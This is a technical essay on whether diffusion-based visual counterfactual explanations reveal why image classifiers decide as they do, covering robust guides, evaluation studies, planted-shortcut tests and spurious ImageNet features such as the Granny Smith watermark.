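Suppose that a program has given a cougar in a photograph a spotted coat, and that the explained classifier now assigns the picture to "cheetah" with a probability of 92%. It is tempting to conclude that this classifier recognises cheetahs by their spots. That conclusion rests on three separate claims:

1. The classifier accepts the edited image as a cheetah.
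2. The spots caused the decision to change.
3. The classifier normally relies on spots to recognise cheetahs.

Validity establishes only the first claim. Suppose the "cougar" logit was originally 5 higher than the "cheetah" logit, and that the effects of the changes add up. The spots shift the difference toward "cheetah" by 1, and a pattern too faint to see shifts it by another 6.4. "Cheetah" ends up 2.4 ahead, which corresponds to a probability of 92%. That probability would still be 80% without the spots but only 2% without the pattern, so the pattern changed the decision, although the viewer sees only the spots.

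The third claim can be false even when the second is true. Spots may be enough to change the decision in this picture even if the classifier usually recognises cheetahs by the dark lines on their faces, or by dry grassland. An edit shows one way to cross the decision boundary, but it doesn't show which features the classifier normally relies on in the photographs it is used to classify.

### Why realism can hide the reason

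Ordinary classifiers can learn from patterns that people cannot see, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier chose that class, and then labelled the image with it. To a person, about nine in ten of the new labels were wrong. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat".

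A new network trained only on these images still classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned patterns from the invisible changes that also help classify real photographs. These patterns are therefore unlikely to be meaningless noise, but the experiment does not show how much a normally trained classifier relies on them compared with visible shapes and textures.

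A method restricted to visible, realistic changes cannot show patterns that people can't see. If the classifier relies on such patterns, the method has to find another edit that changes the decision, and the reader then mistakes that edit for what the classifier usually relies on. An invisible perturbation might then be the more faithful explanation, although the reader would learn nothing from it.

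### A robust classifier is a different classifier

A robust guide makes this problem worse because adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to these patterns. The guide and the explained classifier may therefore respond to different features of the same photograph.

In the DiG-IN paper, Augustin and colleagues searched for images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. For a class y and classifiers f and g, the program adjusts the inputs of Stable Diffusion to solve

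maximise:  p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

Augustin and colleagues chose an adversarially trained vision transformer as f and an ordinary one of the same size as g. Each search started from a picture that Stable Diffusion had made from the prompt "a photograph of" the class. Both networks classified most of these starting pictures correctly and confidently. During the search, the objects kept their shapes but lost most of their texture, and their surfaces became smooth and cartoon-like. The robust network's confidence rose, while the ordinary network's fell to zero. They conclude that robust networks rely more on shape, as earlier studies had found.

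The images show that a robust network can find strong evidence for a class where an ordinary one finds none. Because the search targets extreme cases, they don't show how often the two networks disagree on real photographs. If a hospital's classifier relies on fine tissue texture, a robust guide may add outlines instead, and the edited scan would look convincing because of those outlines rather than the texture.

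Ordinary classifiers also differ from one another. In the same experiments, the search produced images of empty wine glasses that a ConvNeXt network classified as "goblet" and a vision transformer classified as "red wine". A counterfactual made for one accurate network should therefore not be used to explain another, even if neither is robust.

### Three ways to recognise an adversarial example

The accounts of adversarial examples described earlier suggest different tests. Browne and Swift hold that what matters is whether a person can understand the change, so the natural test is to show the pictures to people. Freiesleben holds that the classifier must have made a mistake, so the tester needs to know the true class of the edited image. Väth and colleagues adopt this second criterion and use other classifiers' predictions in place of the true class, a measure called oracle accuracy.

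A year later, the same group proposed a third criterion, which is how probable the edited image is under the distribution of real images. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) require both counterfactuals and adversarial examples to be valid and close to the original, but a counterfactual must also be probable and an adversarial example improbable. To measure this, they use a diffusion model to estimate how many more bits per pixel value are needed to store the edited image than the original, since an unrealistic image should need more.

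The criterion worked well on small face photographs to which the program had to add glasses. Counterfactuals needed 0.4 bits fewer than the originals on average, and adversarial examples 1.1 bits more. The other test used SportBalls, an artificial dataset in which every picture contains three balls of up to five kinds and the classifier has to detect soccer balls. The counterfactuals needed 0.3 extra bits and the adversarial examples 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4 among the counterfactuals, so the criterion hardly separated the two. People could tell them apart at once, however, because the soccer balls had disappeared from the counterfactuals and nothing visible had changed in the adversarial examples.

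The right change to a SportBalls image is to remove or replace every soccer ball. This follows from the task rather than from the classifier, which might have learned to look for black patches instead. All three criteria share this limitation. If a guide draws a convincing cheetah but an invisible pattern changes the decision, the picture may still pass tests with other classifiers, human viewers and a diffusion model. These tests can establish that a cheetah is visible, but not that the explained classifier responded to it.

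### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raised a different doubt in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Let zⱼ be a classifier's logit for class j, and let h be any smooth function of the image. A second classifier has the logits

zⱼ′(x) = zⱼ(x) + h(x)  for every class j

As with the energies discussed earlier, the shift leaves every probability unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of h, which can look like anything. Someone could choose h so that the gradient of the cheetah logit resembles a cheetah, even though the classifier uses the colour of the grass to classify the image.

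The objection does not apply to the gradient of the log-probability. For the second classifier, this is

gradient of log p(k | x) = gradient of zₖ + gradient of h − Σⱼ p(j | x) · (gradient of zⱼ + gradient of h)

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum contains the gradient of h exactly once, and the two copies cancel. What remains is the first classifier's gradient:

gradient of zₖ − Σⱼ p(j | x) · gradient of zⱼ

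For example, suppose an image has two pixel values and the classifier gives cheetah and cougar 50% each. The gradient of the cheetah logit is (2, 0) and that of the cougar logit is (−1, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0), and subtracting it from the cheetah logit's gradient gives (1.5, 0), the gradient of the log-probability of "cheetah". Adding a function with gradient (0, 10) to both logits changes the cheetah logit's gradient to (2, 10). A search that follows this gradient would mostly change the second pixel value, which has no effect on the decision. The average also changes, to (0.5, 10), so the gradient of the log-probability is still (1.5, 0).

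Sparse edits and the method of *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* use log-probabilities for both the guide and the explained classifier, so arbitrary logit shifts cannot affect them. The objection applies to searches that raise the logit, including Kaur and colleagues' search and the readability check described earlier. When a logit search gives better pictures than a log-probability search, the difference comes from the part of the logit that all classes share. In the energy account, this part describes how typical an image is, so it works like an image prior inside the classifier and may improve the picture without influencing the decision. A logit search is therefore suitable for checking whether gradients are readable, but a log-probability search is better for explaining a decision.

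The cancellation guarantees the same gradient only for classifiers that agree on all images, including unrealistic ones. Two classifiers that agree on every real photograph may still have very different log-probability gradients away from the data manifold.

### The 2023 evaluation of the guided method

Väth and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the 2022 diffusion method with a robust guide. They used seven networks and all 50 validation photographs from each of six ImageNet classes (cheetah, Chesapeake Bay retriever, mashed potato, coral reef, alp and burrito), and edited each photograph towards 11 target classes. They did this with and without the guide, and with and without the clean-image estimate. The four settings together produced 92,400 pictures in about two days.

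The main results use the method's standard settings, the robust ResNet-50 as the guide, and one closely related target for each class, such as leopard for cheetah. In the table, "reaches target" is the share of edits that the explained network classifies as the target class. The last five columns give oracle accuracy measured with each of the other networks. All figures are percentages.

| Explained network | Accuracy | Reaches target | Robust ResNet-50 | AlexNet | U-Net | ConvNeXt | Swin |
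|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 84 | – | 72 | 76 | 69 | 66 |
| AlexNet | 63.3 | 99 | 32 | – | 43 | 38 | 39 |
| U-Net, trained on noisy images | not given | 99 | 36 | 48 | – | 57 | 53 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.8 | 95 | 28 | 36 | 40 | – | 54 |
| Swin | 87.3 | 90 | 30 | 41 | 45 | 64 | – |
| SimCLR | 74.2 | 45 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| Random weights | 0 | 0 | 21 | 23 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

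The robust network was the only one whose edited images the other networks usually assigned to the target class, with an oracle accuracy of about 70%. For the ordinary networks, most combinations stayed below 50%. The robust network itself reached the target less often than AlexNet, ConvNeXt or Swin, so ranking the methods by validity alone would have put the best explanations near the bottom. These figures are averages over six classes whose results differed widely, with standard deviations often above 10 percentage points and as high as 23.

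Väth and colleagues infer that most of the ordinary classifiers rely on features that do not define the class, and that users should trust them less. This goes too far. The edits show that such features can change a decision, but a network with 87.8% accuracy may still use sensible features on most photographs. The result is better evidence that the pictures often fail to show why the classifier changed its decision.

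The network with random weights is the most informative case. It classified none of its own edits as the target class, yet the other networks classified 14% to 23% of them as the target class with the guide, and at most 4% without it. Comparing these figures with those for ConvNeXt roughly shows how much each network contributes. In the next table, "guide only" is the random network with the guide, and "neither" is the random network without it.

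| Judge | Neither | ConvNeXt only | Guide only | ConvNeXt and guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| U-Net | 1% | 5% | 22% | 40% |
| Swin | 0% | 20% | 14% | 54% |

With AlexNet or the U-Net as judge, ConvNeXt alone adds almost nothing recognisable, while the guide alone adds about 20 points. Together they add more than the sum of their separate effects, so the explained classifier does influence which features appear. The random gradients may have disturbed the guide, so "guide only" could understate the effect of a guide by itself.

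ConvNeXt's counterfactuals have higher oracle accuracy when Swin is the oracle than when the other classifiers are. Swin may detect subtle features that AlexNet misses, or Swin and ConvNeXt may have learned similar patterns that people can't see, so that an adversarial example for one fools the other. Oracle accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, and a classifier trained on different data would be a more reliable oracle.

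The evaluation also shows that much of the visible change is unrelated to the target. The LPIPS distance between original and edit was 0.29 for ConvNeXt with the guide and still 0.22 for the random network without it. The diffusion model has to redraw the half-noised photograph whichever classifier is used, so a viewer comparing the two pictures will notice many changes that the classifier didn't cause. Realism doesn't help to identify the classifier's contribution, since the random network's pictures had a better FID than the robust network's (1.18 against 1.87).

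Without the clean-image estimate, the share of ConvNeXt's edits in which Swin recognised the target fell from 54% to 24%. For the random network, dropping the estimate changed oracle accuracy by at most three points, which confirms that its visible features came from the guide. With the other ten, mostly unrelated targets, even the robust network's oracle accuracy fell to between 45% and 54%. Unrelated targets, such as pizza for an image of a cheetah, are a poor test of what a classifier knows about the original class.

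### Changing the guide

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* reports contrary evidence. The researchers explained three ordinary classifiers, Swin, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, with three guides: the robust ResNet-50 and two robust vision transformers. For the same explained classifier, changing the guide altered the pictures about as much as changing the random seed. One would expect larger differences if the features came mainly from the guide.

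The evidence is stronger because the three guides do not all respond to the same things. When the researchers made counterfactuals for each robust network directly, the edits varied between networks, but much of this variation disappeared when the same networks served as guides.

In counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", the robust ResNet-50 adds text, a spurious feature (the next section describes a direct test with watermarks). The edits for Swin and ConvNeXt contain no such text, although they used the same ResNet-50 as their guide, so the guide's spurious features do not always carry over to the edits. The researchers suggest that Swin and ConvNeXt may have lost this feature because they were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

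However, the test is small and has no measurements. It covers two photographs, and the researchers compared the pictures by eye. More importantly, changing the guide can only reveal what the guides do not have in common. Write the gradient of guide i as

wᵢ = s + eᵢ

where s is the part that all guides share and eᵢ is peculiar to one of them. Replacing guide 1 with guide 2 changes the gradient by e₂ − e₁, and s drops out. If all three guides add spots to a cheetah, every picture will have spots, even if the explained classifier ignores them.

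The three guides probably share much of their bias. They all learned from ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned them to resist the same kinds of perturbation, and they probably rely more on shape than ordinary networks do. The diffusion model and the distance penalty also stayed the same. The random-weights test can detect a shared bias because it keeps the guide and removes the explained classifier's knowledge. Target features still appeared in that test. The two results are compatible because having a guide matters a great deal, even though the choice among similar guides matters little.

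### Tests with a known cause

For most photographs, nobody knows why a classifier chose a class, so an explanation can't be checked against the true reason. One solution is to train a classifier on data with a deliberate shortcut, confirm that it uses the shortcut, and see whether the counterfactuals reveal it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*.

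Their simplest dataset, Square, shows a grey square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the class, but in the training data the background's brightness is correlated with it. The background is larger, and the classifier learns to use it instead. In another test, the researchers added a small copyright tag to face photographs so that the tag was correlated with smiling.

The study that proposed Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) compared it with three other diffusion methods: ACE and DiME, introduced earlier, and FastDiME, a faster successor of DiME. It measured how often each method's edits changed the classifier's decision, and how often they also changed the decision of a copy. The copy was a new network trained from different starting weights to imitate the original's outputs. An edit that exploits a peculiarity of the original's weights should fail on the copy.

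For Square, they also calculated a score for the known cause:

score = share of edits that change the dominant feature / share of cases in which the classifier follows that feature

A score of 100% means that the edits show the background as often as they should. The table gives all results in percent.

| Method | Tag: decision changed | Tag: copy agrees | Square: decision changed | Square: copy agrees | Square: known cause |
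|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 |

DiME changed almost a third of the decisions on Square without revealing the background, which is direct evidence that a valid edit made with a diffusion model can miss the real cause. On the faces without the tag, ACE changed 99% of the smile decisions, and the copy agreed with 98% of the changes. With the tag, these figures dropped to 34% and 55.9%. This result is just as worrying, because it shows that a method can do well on an ordinary benchmark and fail when there is a shortcut to find.

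SCE did much better, probably because of how it gets its gradients. It steers the search with a smoother network trained to imitate the explained classifier on altered and adversarial inputs. Like a robust guide, this network has more useful gradients, but it learns from the classifier's outputs instead of the correct labels, so its training encourages it to copy the classifier's shortcuts. Without the smoothing, SCE changed only 2% of the decisions on Square. Without the diffusion model, it changed 48.5%, but the separate copy used for judging agreed with only 41.4% of those changes. The agreement score does favour SCE somewhat, since the network that steers the search and the one that judges the result both imitate the classifier.

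Neither this study nor its successor included the 2022 guided method, so it is still unclear how well a robust guide reveals a planted shortcut. SCE's approach suggests that the method would improve if the guide were trained on the explained classifier's outputs.

### When the scores disagree

In the successor paper, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) explain why agreement between networks is not enough. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data will also fool the copy. In their tests on hair colour, the copy agreed with 96.5% of SCE's changes, but many of the pictures contained masks and textures that did not belong on a face.

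They also replaced the score for the known cause, because a value above 100% is no better than one below it. If r is the old score as a ratio, the new score is exp(−|ln r|), so r = 0.5 and r = 2 both give 50%. Their own method, DiDAE, changes one learned feature direction at a time and uses a diffusion model to draw the result. On Square, DiDAE scored 96.5% and SCE scored 81.5%.

Their preferred measure is whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A teacher who knows the true class inspects each edit. If the edit changed only the shortcut, it goes into the training set with its original label, and the researchers train the classifier further. If A is the accuracy on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class, the gain is

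gain = (A after − A before) / (1 − A before)

An improvement from 60% to 90%, for example, is a gain of 75%. Bender and colleagues argue that an invisible pattern cannot produce a gain because the classifier learns nothing about the shortcut from it.

But a high gain does not mean that most pictures are faithful. On Square, DiME produced a change that the copy confirmed for only 8% of the images, yet its gain was 69.1%, so a few good edits were apparently enough to produce a high gain. Gain also depends on the set-up. In the 2025 tests, also on Square, DiME's gain was 9.3%, and FastDiME's rose from −3.3% in 2025 to 66.3% in 2026. Gain is useful for choosing a method for repair, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular picture is faithful.

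Bender and colleagues use a stricter check on individual edits, which they call a verified flip. The program first changes one feature direction and uses a linear approximation to predict whether the decision will change. It then generates the image, runs the real classifier on it, and measures whether the intended feature has moved in the intended direction. The researchers tested this on a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats, after planting jets of water in its training data as a shortcut.

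| Feature direction | Predicted changes | Verified changes |
|---|---|---|
| Water jet (planted) | 444 | 92 |
| "Hertfordshire" (automatic label) | 309 | 4 |

The prediction alone would have made "Hertfordshire" look almost as important as the water jet. After verification, the planted cause clearly ranked first. But verification confirms only that the intended feature changed, not that everything else stayed the same. In another test, edits that should have added railway tracks often rearranged the whole scene.

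### Alignment with the decision boundary

Comparing the edit with the classifier's own decision boundary might seem more direct. The shortest path across the boundary is at right angles to it, along its normal. In 2026, Bender and colleagues included alignment with the normal in their definition of a faithful counterfactual. If w is the normal, x the original image and x̃ the edited image, the cosine of the angle between x − x̃ and w should be close to 1 or −1.

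By itself, this condition would favour adversarial examples. For a linear classifier, the smallest adversarial change under the l2 distance lies along the normal, so its cosine is perfect. Bender and colleagues therefore also require the image to be realistic and its close neighbours to receive the same class. They acknowledge that nobody can check these conditions directly for real images, so they measure agreement with a copy and the known cause instead.

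Chowdhury and colleagues build the boundary into the method. Mirror-CFE, as they call it, works with the features z that the classifier computes just before its last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. If w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b the difference between their biases, the method moves the features to

z′ = z − 2k · (w · z + b) · w / |w|²

With k = 0.5, the new point lies on the boundary. With k = 1, it is the mirror image of the original, and the two classes swap probabilities. For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and z = (2, 1), the lead w · z is 10. The point on the boundary is (0.8, −0.6), with a lead of 0, and the mirror image is (−0.4, −2.2), with a lead of −10. The published formula divides by |w| instead of |w|², which is correct only if w has length 1. In this example, with k = 0.5, it would overshoot the boundary and give a lead of −40.

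A second network then turns the new features into a picture. Chowdhury and colleagues measure faithfulness by feeding the picture back into the classifier and comparing its features and confidence with the intended ones. But the second network is trained to make these match, and it can do so with changes that people can't see. In most of the clothing examples they show, and in their blood-cell example, the first picture past the boundary looked like an adversarial example. Visible features of the target class appeared only further from the boundary.

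Moving along the normal to the classifier's decision boundary also tends to change several things at once. In the hair-colour tests, an older method that does this changed hair, make-up and apparent gender together, because the classifier had learned all of them. The result may accurately reflect the classifier, but the viewer cannot tell which change mattered.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested for invisible patterns by blurring each edited image slightly and running the classifier again. On handwritten digits, the share of edits that reached the target fell from 100% to 61% for one earlier method and to 79% for another, but only to 99% for Mirror-CFE. On blood cells, the share stayed at 99% even for plain projected gradient descent and for Mirror-CFE's first pictures past the boundary, the kind that looked adversarial to the researchers. So although a decision that changes back after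 blurring is a warning sign, passing the test is little evidence that an edit is free of invisible patterns.

### A short protocol

The controls below test whether a feature noticed in a set of counterfactuals, such as spots on a coat, comes from the classifier or the image prior. Around 50 randomly chosen photographs are a reasonable start, with the same random seeds in every run so that differences come from the control. The table assumes a diffusion method with a guide, and the rows about the guide do not apply to methods without one.

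| Control | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Save the edited image and classify it again | Not the target class | The first claim fails, so discard the picture |
| Run the diffusion model with no classifier and no guide | The feature appears anyway | It comes from the image prior |
| Replace the explained classifier with random weights and keep the guide | The feature appears | The guide or the image prior can supply it alone |
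| Remove the guide and keep the explained classifier | The feature still appears | The guide is not its source |
| | The probability rises but nothing visible changes | The classifier accepts invisible changes, so the visible feature needs other evidence |
| Use a guide with different training data | The feature disappears | It depends on the choice of guide |
| Blur the edited image and the original equally | Only the edited image changes class | The decision probably depends on a faint pattern |
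| Copy the original pixels back over the feature | The target class remains | The feature was not necessary, and something else changed the decision |
| Ask copies of the classifier trained from new starting weights | Most reject the target class | The edit exploits one network's weights |
| Repeat the method on a classifier with a planted shortcut | The shortcut does not appear | A missing feature in other pictures means little |

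The first control should apply to every picture, and it takes almost no extra work. The random-weights control is the next most useful because it exposes a bias that all guides share. If spots appear in 40 of 50 pictures with the explained classifier and in 35 with random weights, we can infer little about the classifier from them. If the counts are 40 and 3, the classifier's gradient must have contributed to the spots.

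Copying pixels back tests the second claim most directly. In the example at the start, removing the spots would leave the probability of "cheetah" at 80%, so the spots could not be the main cause. A visible seam can itself change the decision, so the pasted area needs soft edges, and the tester should paste an unrelated area of the same size for comparison. It also helps to add the feature alone to the original photograph, because if two features are each sufficient, removing only one changes nothing.

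A feature that passes these controls probably helped change the classifier's decisions on the edited pictures. The third claim, that the classifier normally relies on this feature, needs evidence from unedited photographs.

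## From a suspicious picture to a confirmed finding

In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues noticed that marks resembling text kept appearing when they edited photographs towards "Granny Smith", the green apple. Text is not part of an apple, so the classifier seemed to have learned a spurious feature. As the previous section explained, the edits alone could not establish this. A developer can test such a suspicion in five steps:

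1. Make edits from many photographs and note any feature that keeps appearing with one target class but does not belong to it.
2. Look for the feature in the training images of that class, and compare other classes.
3. Add the feature to real photographs of other things, or remove it from real photographs of the class.
4. Measure how often the decision changes, and compare a control, such as a different mark of the same size.
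5. Repeat the measurement on other classifiers.

The third step removes the main doubt about counterfactuals because pasting a watermark onto a real photograph involves no guide classifier or diffusion model. If the decision changes, the classifier is reacting either to the mark or to the loss of the pixels beneath it, and the control in step 4 helps to separate the two.

### The Granny Smith watermark

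Almost none of the Granny Smith training images contained ordinary text, so Boreiko and colleagues suspected the watermarks that picture agencies print across their photographs. They checked the 1,300 images by hand and found watermarks in 90 (7%), 53 of them from one agency, iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarked pictures, but Granny Smith seemed to be the only class with so many watermarks of a single type.

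They then added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs. In one example, the robust ResNet-50 gave a photograph a 95% probability of showing a bell pepper. With the watermark, it gave the "Granny Smith" class a probability of 65%. The next table shows the effect on the whole test set for the robust ResNet-50, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a more accurate EfficientNet. Precision is the share of photographs assigned to "Granny Smith" that show one, and recall is the share of real Granny Smiths that the network finds. Each cell gives the percentage before and after adding the watermark.

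| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, Granny Smith | Recall, Granny Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5 → 50.4 | 61.1 → 43.8 | 73.3 → 70.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 93.3 → 83.3 |
| EfficientNet | 86.6 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 68.3 | 93.3 → 93.3 |

The falls in precision are large, but they are based on few photographs. All the percentages for Granny Smith are consistent with a test set containing 30 pictures of the apple. That number is plausible because ImageNet has 50 such pictures per class, or 50,000 in total, and the researchers used 20,000 of them for calibration. If it is right, we can calculate the number of false alarms, meaning photographs of something else that a network labelled "Granny Smith". We can also compare the increase in false alarms with that of an average class, since every wrong answer is a false alarm for exactly one of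 the 1,000 classes.

| Classifier | False alarms before | False alarms after | Average increase per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 14 | 27 | 2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 3 | 22 | 4 |
| EfficientNet | 3 | 13 | 1 |

In all three networks, false alarms for Granny Smith rose several times more than for the average class. This supports the hypothesis better than the general loss of accuracy does. Boreiko and colleagues attribute that loss to the watermark's lines, which resemble a bow, a safety pin or a reel. The watermark has no apple-like features, so its effect on this class probably comes from the training images.

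Even so, 22 of about 30,000 photographs were false alarms, a rate below 0.1%, so the watermark alone rarely produces the answer "Granny Smith". It probably matters mostly for objects that already look somewhat like an apple. Testing a second watermark with different lettering would also show whether the networks respond to this agency's mark or to any text.

The EfficientNet was trained partly on JFT-300M, a much larger private image collection that Boreiko and colleagues suggest contains the same watermarks. Alternatively, an earlier network that produced labels for the EfficientNet's training may have passed on a shortcut from ImageNet.

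A fault in one robust network may not occur in other networks. The diffusion-based edits for Swin and ConvNeXt, for example, contained no text. But those networks could still have the fault, and pasting the watermark onto test photographs would show whether it also affects their predictions.

### Cages, anglers, flowers and tigers

Boreiko and colleagues also found suspicious features for "white shark" and "tench", a freshwater fish. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* added "bee" and "tiger cat".

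| Target class | What appears in the edits | What the training images contain |
|---|---|---|
| White shark | Grids like the bars of a cage | Parts of the cages that protect divers |
| Tench | Human fingers and faces | Anglers holding up their catch |
| Bee | Flowers, without a bee | Flowers, often much larger than the bee |
| Tiger cat | Tiger faces | Tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class |

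In the shark case, Boreiko and colleagues edited a photograph of a coral reef towards two kinds of shark. The "tiger shark" edit added a shark coming in from the left, while the "white shark" edit added only a grid. Grids appeared frequently for "white shark" but not for "tiger shark" or "hammerhead", so the search does not draw them in every underwater scene. A saliency map of the same photograph could not have revealed the link between grids and "white shark", because the reef has no cage to highlight.

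For all four classes, however, the evidence stops at the second step. The edits show a feature and the training images suggest a likely source, but the researchers measured an effect on real photographs only for the watermark. The cages and anglers appeared in some of the diffusion-based edits for Swin and ConvNeXt, and the flowers and tiger faces appeared in edits for both. But the robust ResNet-50 that guided these edits had learned the same features. A developer could test the bee case directly by photographing the same flowers with and without a bee.

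The tiger-cat case differs from the shark case, where one might remove the cages from the pictures. If people labelled photographs of tigers as "tiger cat", a classifier that associates tiger faces with this class has learned the labels accurately, and the remedy is to correct them.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Flowers are also a reasonable clue for a person who is looking for a bee. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore call a spurious feature harmful only if it can trigger the class without the object being present. They distinguish two situations, which can overlap:

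- A class extends to pictures that belong to no class. For example, networks label a bird feeder without a bird as "hummingbird".
- Two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Water jets occur with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training images, so networks label many fountains "fireboat".

An ordinary accuracy test can miss the first kind because it contains few or no pictures of an empty bird feeder. The second kind causes test errors, but the error rate alone is not enough to identify the reason.

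To find such features across all 1,000 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues used the robust ResNet-50 that had produced the watermark edits. Just before its last layer, this network describes an image with 2,048 numbers. The logit of a class is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. For each class, the researchers multiplied the numbers by their weights and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the products vary most across the training images of the class. The logit then splits into separate contributions:

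logit of class k = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

Here αₗ(x) is the contribution of direction l to the logit for image x. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the training images. Another 15% show part of a feeder.

The researchers then visualized each direction by starting from a plain grey image and raising αₗ for 200 steps, staying within an l2 distance of 30 from the starting image. This is almost the same search as for a pixel counterfactual, but it starts without a photograph and raises one part of the logit instead of the target probability. Both searches need a robust network. If the resulting picture shows a feeder but no bird, and the network still classifies it as "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feature is probably harmful.

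For each class, the program drew 128 directions and kept the ten whose pictures had the highest class probability. A machine-learning researcher looked at each picture, the five training images with the largest contribution, and heat maps of the areas responsible. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 suspected features. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, spread over 233 classes. *Salient ImageNet*, an earlier search based on single neurons, had found 630 features in 357 classes, but it missed the bird feeder and did not require features to be harmful.

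To find real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages by the contribution of a suspected feature. From the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class, they kept those that three ordinary networks also assigned to it but that did not show the class object. This left between 77 pictures (for hummingbirds) and 179 (for freight cars, where the feature is graffiti). Some of the pictures classified as "hummingbird" show bees on a feeder, although ImageNet also has a "bee" class.

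This is much stronger evidence than a suspicious edit, since these are ordinary photographs and several networks make the same mistake. It does not show how often the mistake occurs, because the researchers searched for pictures that cause it.

### Measuring and reducing the effect

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of the features into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs of each feature without the class object. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of the class gets a higher class probability than a randomly chosen photograph of the feature alone. For hummingbirds and feeders, a score of 0.5 means that the class probability separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means that every hummingbird photograph gets a higher hummingbird probability than every feeder photograph.

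They also proposed a repair, SpuFix, which needs no retraining. It subtracts the contribution of a spurious feature whenever that contribution is positive:

new logit = old logit − sum over the spurious features of max(αₗ(x), 0)

Suppose the "hummingbird" logit for a picture of a feeder is 12, and the feeder contributes 4. SpuFix lowers the logit to 8, and another class may then have the highest logit. If the feeder's contribution is −1, SpuFix leaves the logit unchanged. To repair a different network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's features that varies most closely, across the training images, with the feeder's contribution in the robust network.

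| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | AUC | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger ImageNet first | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G, several large collections | 89.8 | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. This improves the scores, but some classes remain strongly affected. SpuFix helps the robust network most but lowers its accuracy by 0.6 points. The other three networks improve only slightly, and their accuracy does not change.

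The table exaggerates the weakness of the robust network. The researchers used its features to choose which photographs to look at first, and they selected the test set using the mistakes of four networks, including this one. The comparison between the two versions of ConvNeXt-L is fairer. It also partly answers the question about transfer, because many of the robust network's faults appear in ordinary networks, though to very different degrees.

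### Adding the feature with a generator

Searching for real photographs works only if suitable ones exist. In the DiG-IN paper, Augustin and colleagues instead used Stable Diffusion to insert a suspected feature into a photograph of something else. They started from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and raised the contribution of one direction that Neuhaus and colleagues had marked as harmful for "white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier predicted "white shark", even though the fireboat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. The same procedure worked for a feature of "fireboat".

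They also reversed the usual restriction on the edit, letting the background change while keeping the object nearly the same. When they increased the activation of a neuron linked to "fiddler crab", more sand appeared around the crab, and when they decreased it, the sand disappeared. For "prairie chicken", the feature was dry grass. In both cases, the class probability changed dramatically with little change to the animal.

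These edits come close to the ideal experiment, which changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. But the search follows the classifier's gradient, so faint changes elsewhere could also contribute, as with any counterfactual. Real photographs of empty beaches would provide independent evidence.

In another case, Augustin and colleagues did go from generated pictures to real ones. They examined a CLIP classifier, which chooses the class whose name best matches the image. They searched for pictures that CLIP and an ordinary ConvNeXt classified differently, and generated stone bridges that CLIP labelled "steel arch bridge". CLIP made the same mistake on real photographs of similar bridges, which they retrieved from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images. It also mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. Counterfactuals towards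 "viaduct" mainly changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by shape rather than material.

### Retinal disease: data and classifiers

Medical images make these steps harder. A layperson can tell that a cage is not part of a shark, but recognising an irrelevant mark on a retina takes training. Developers also cannot easily add a lesion to a real eye.

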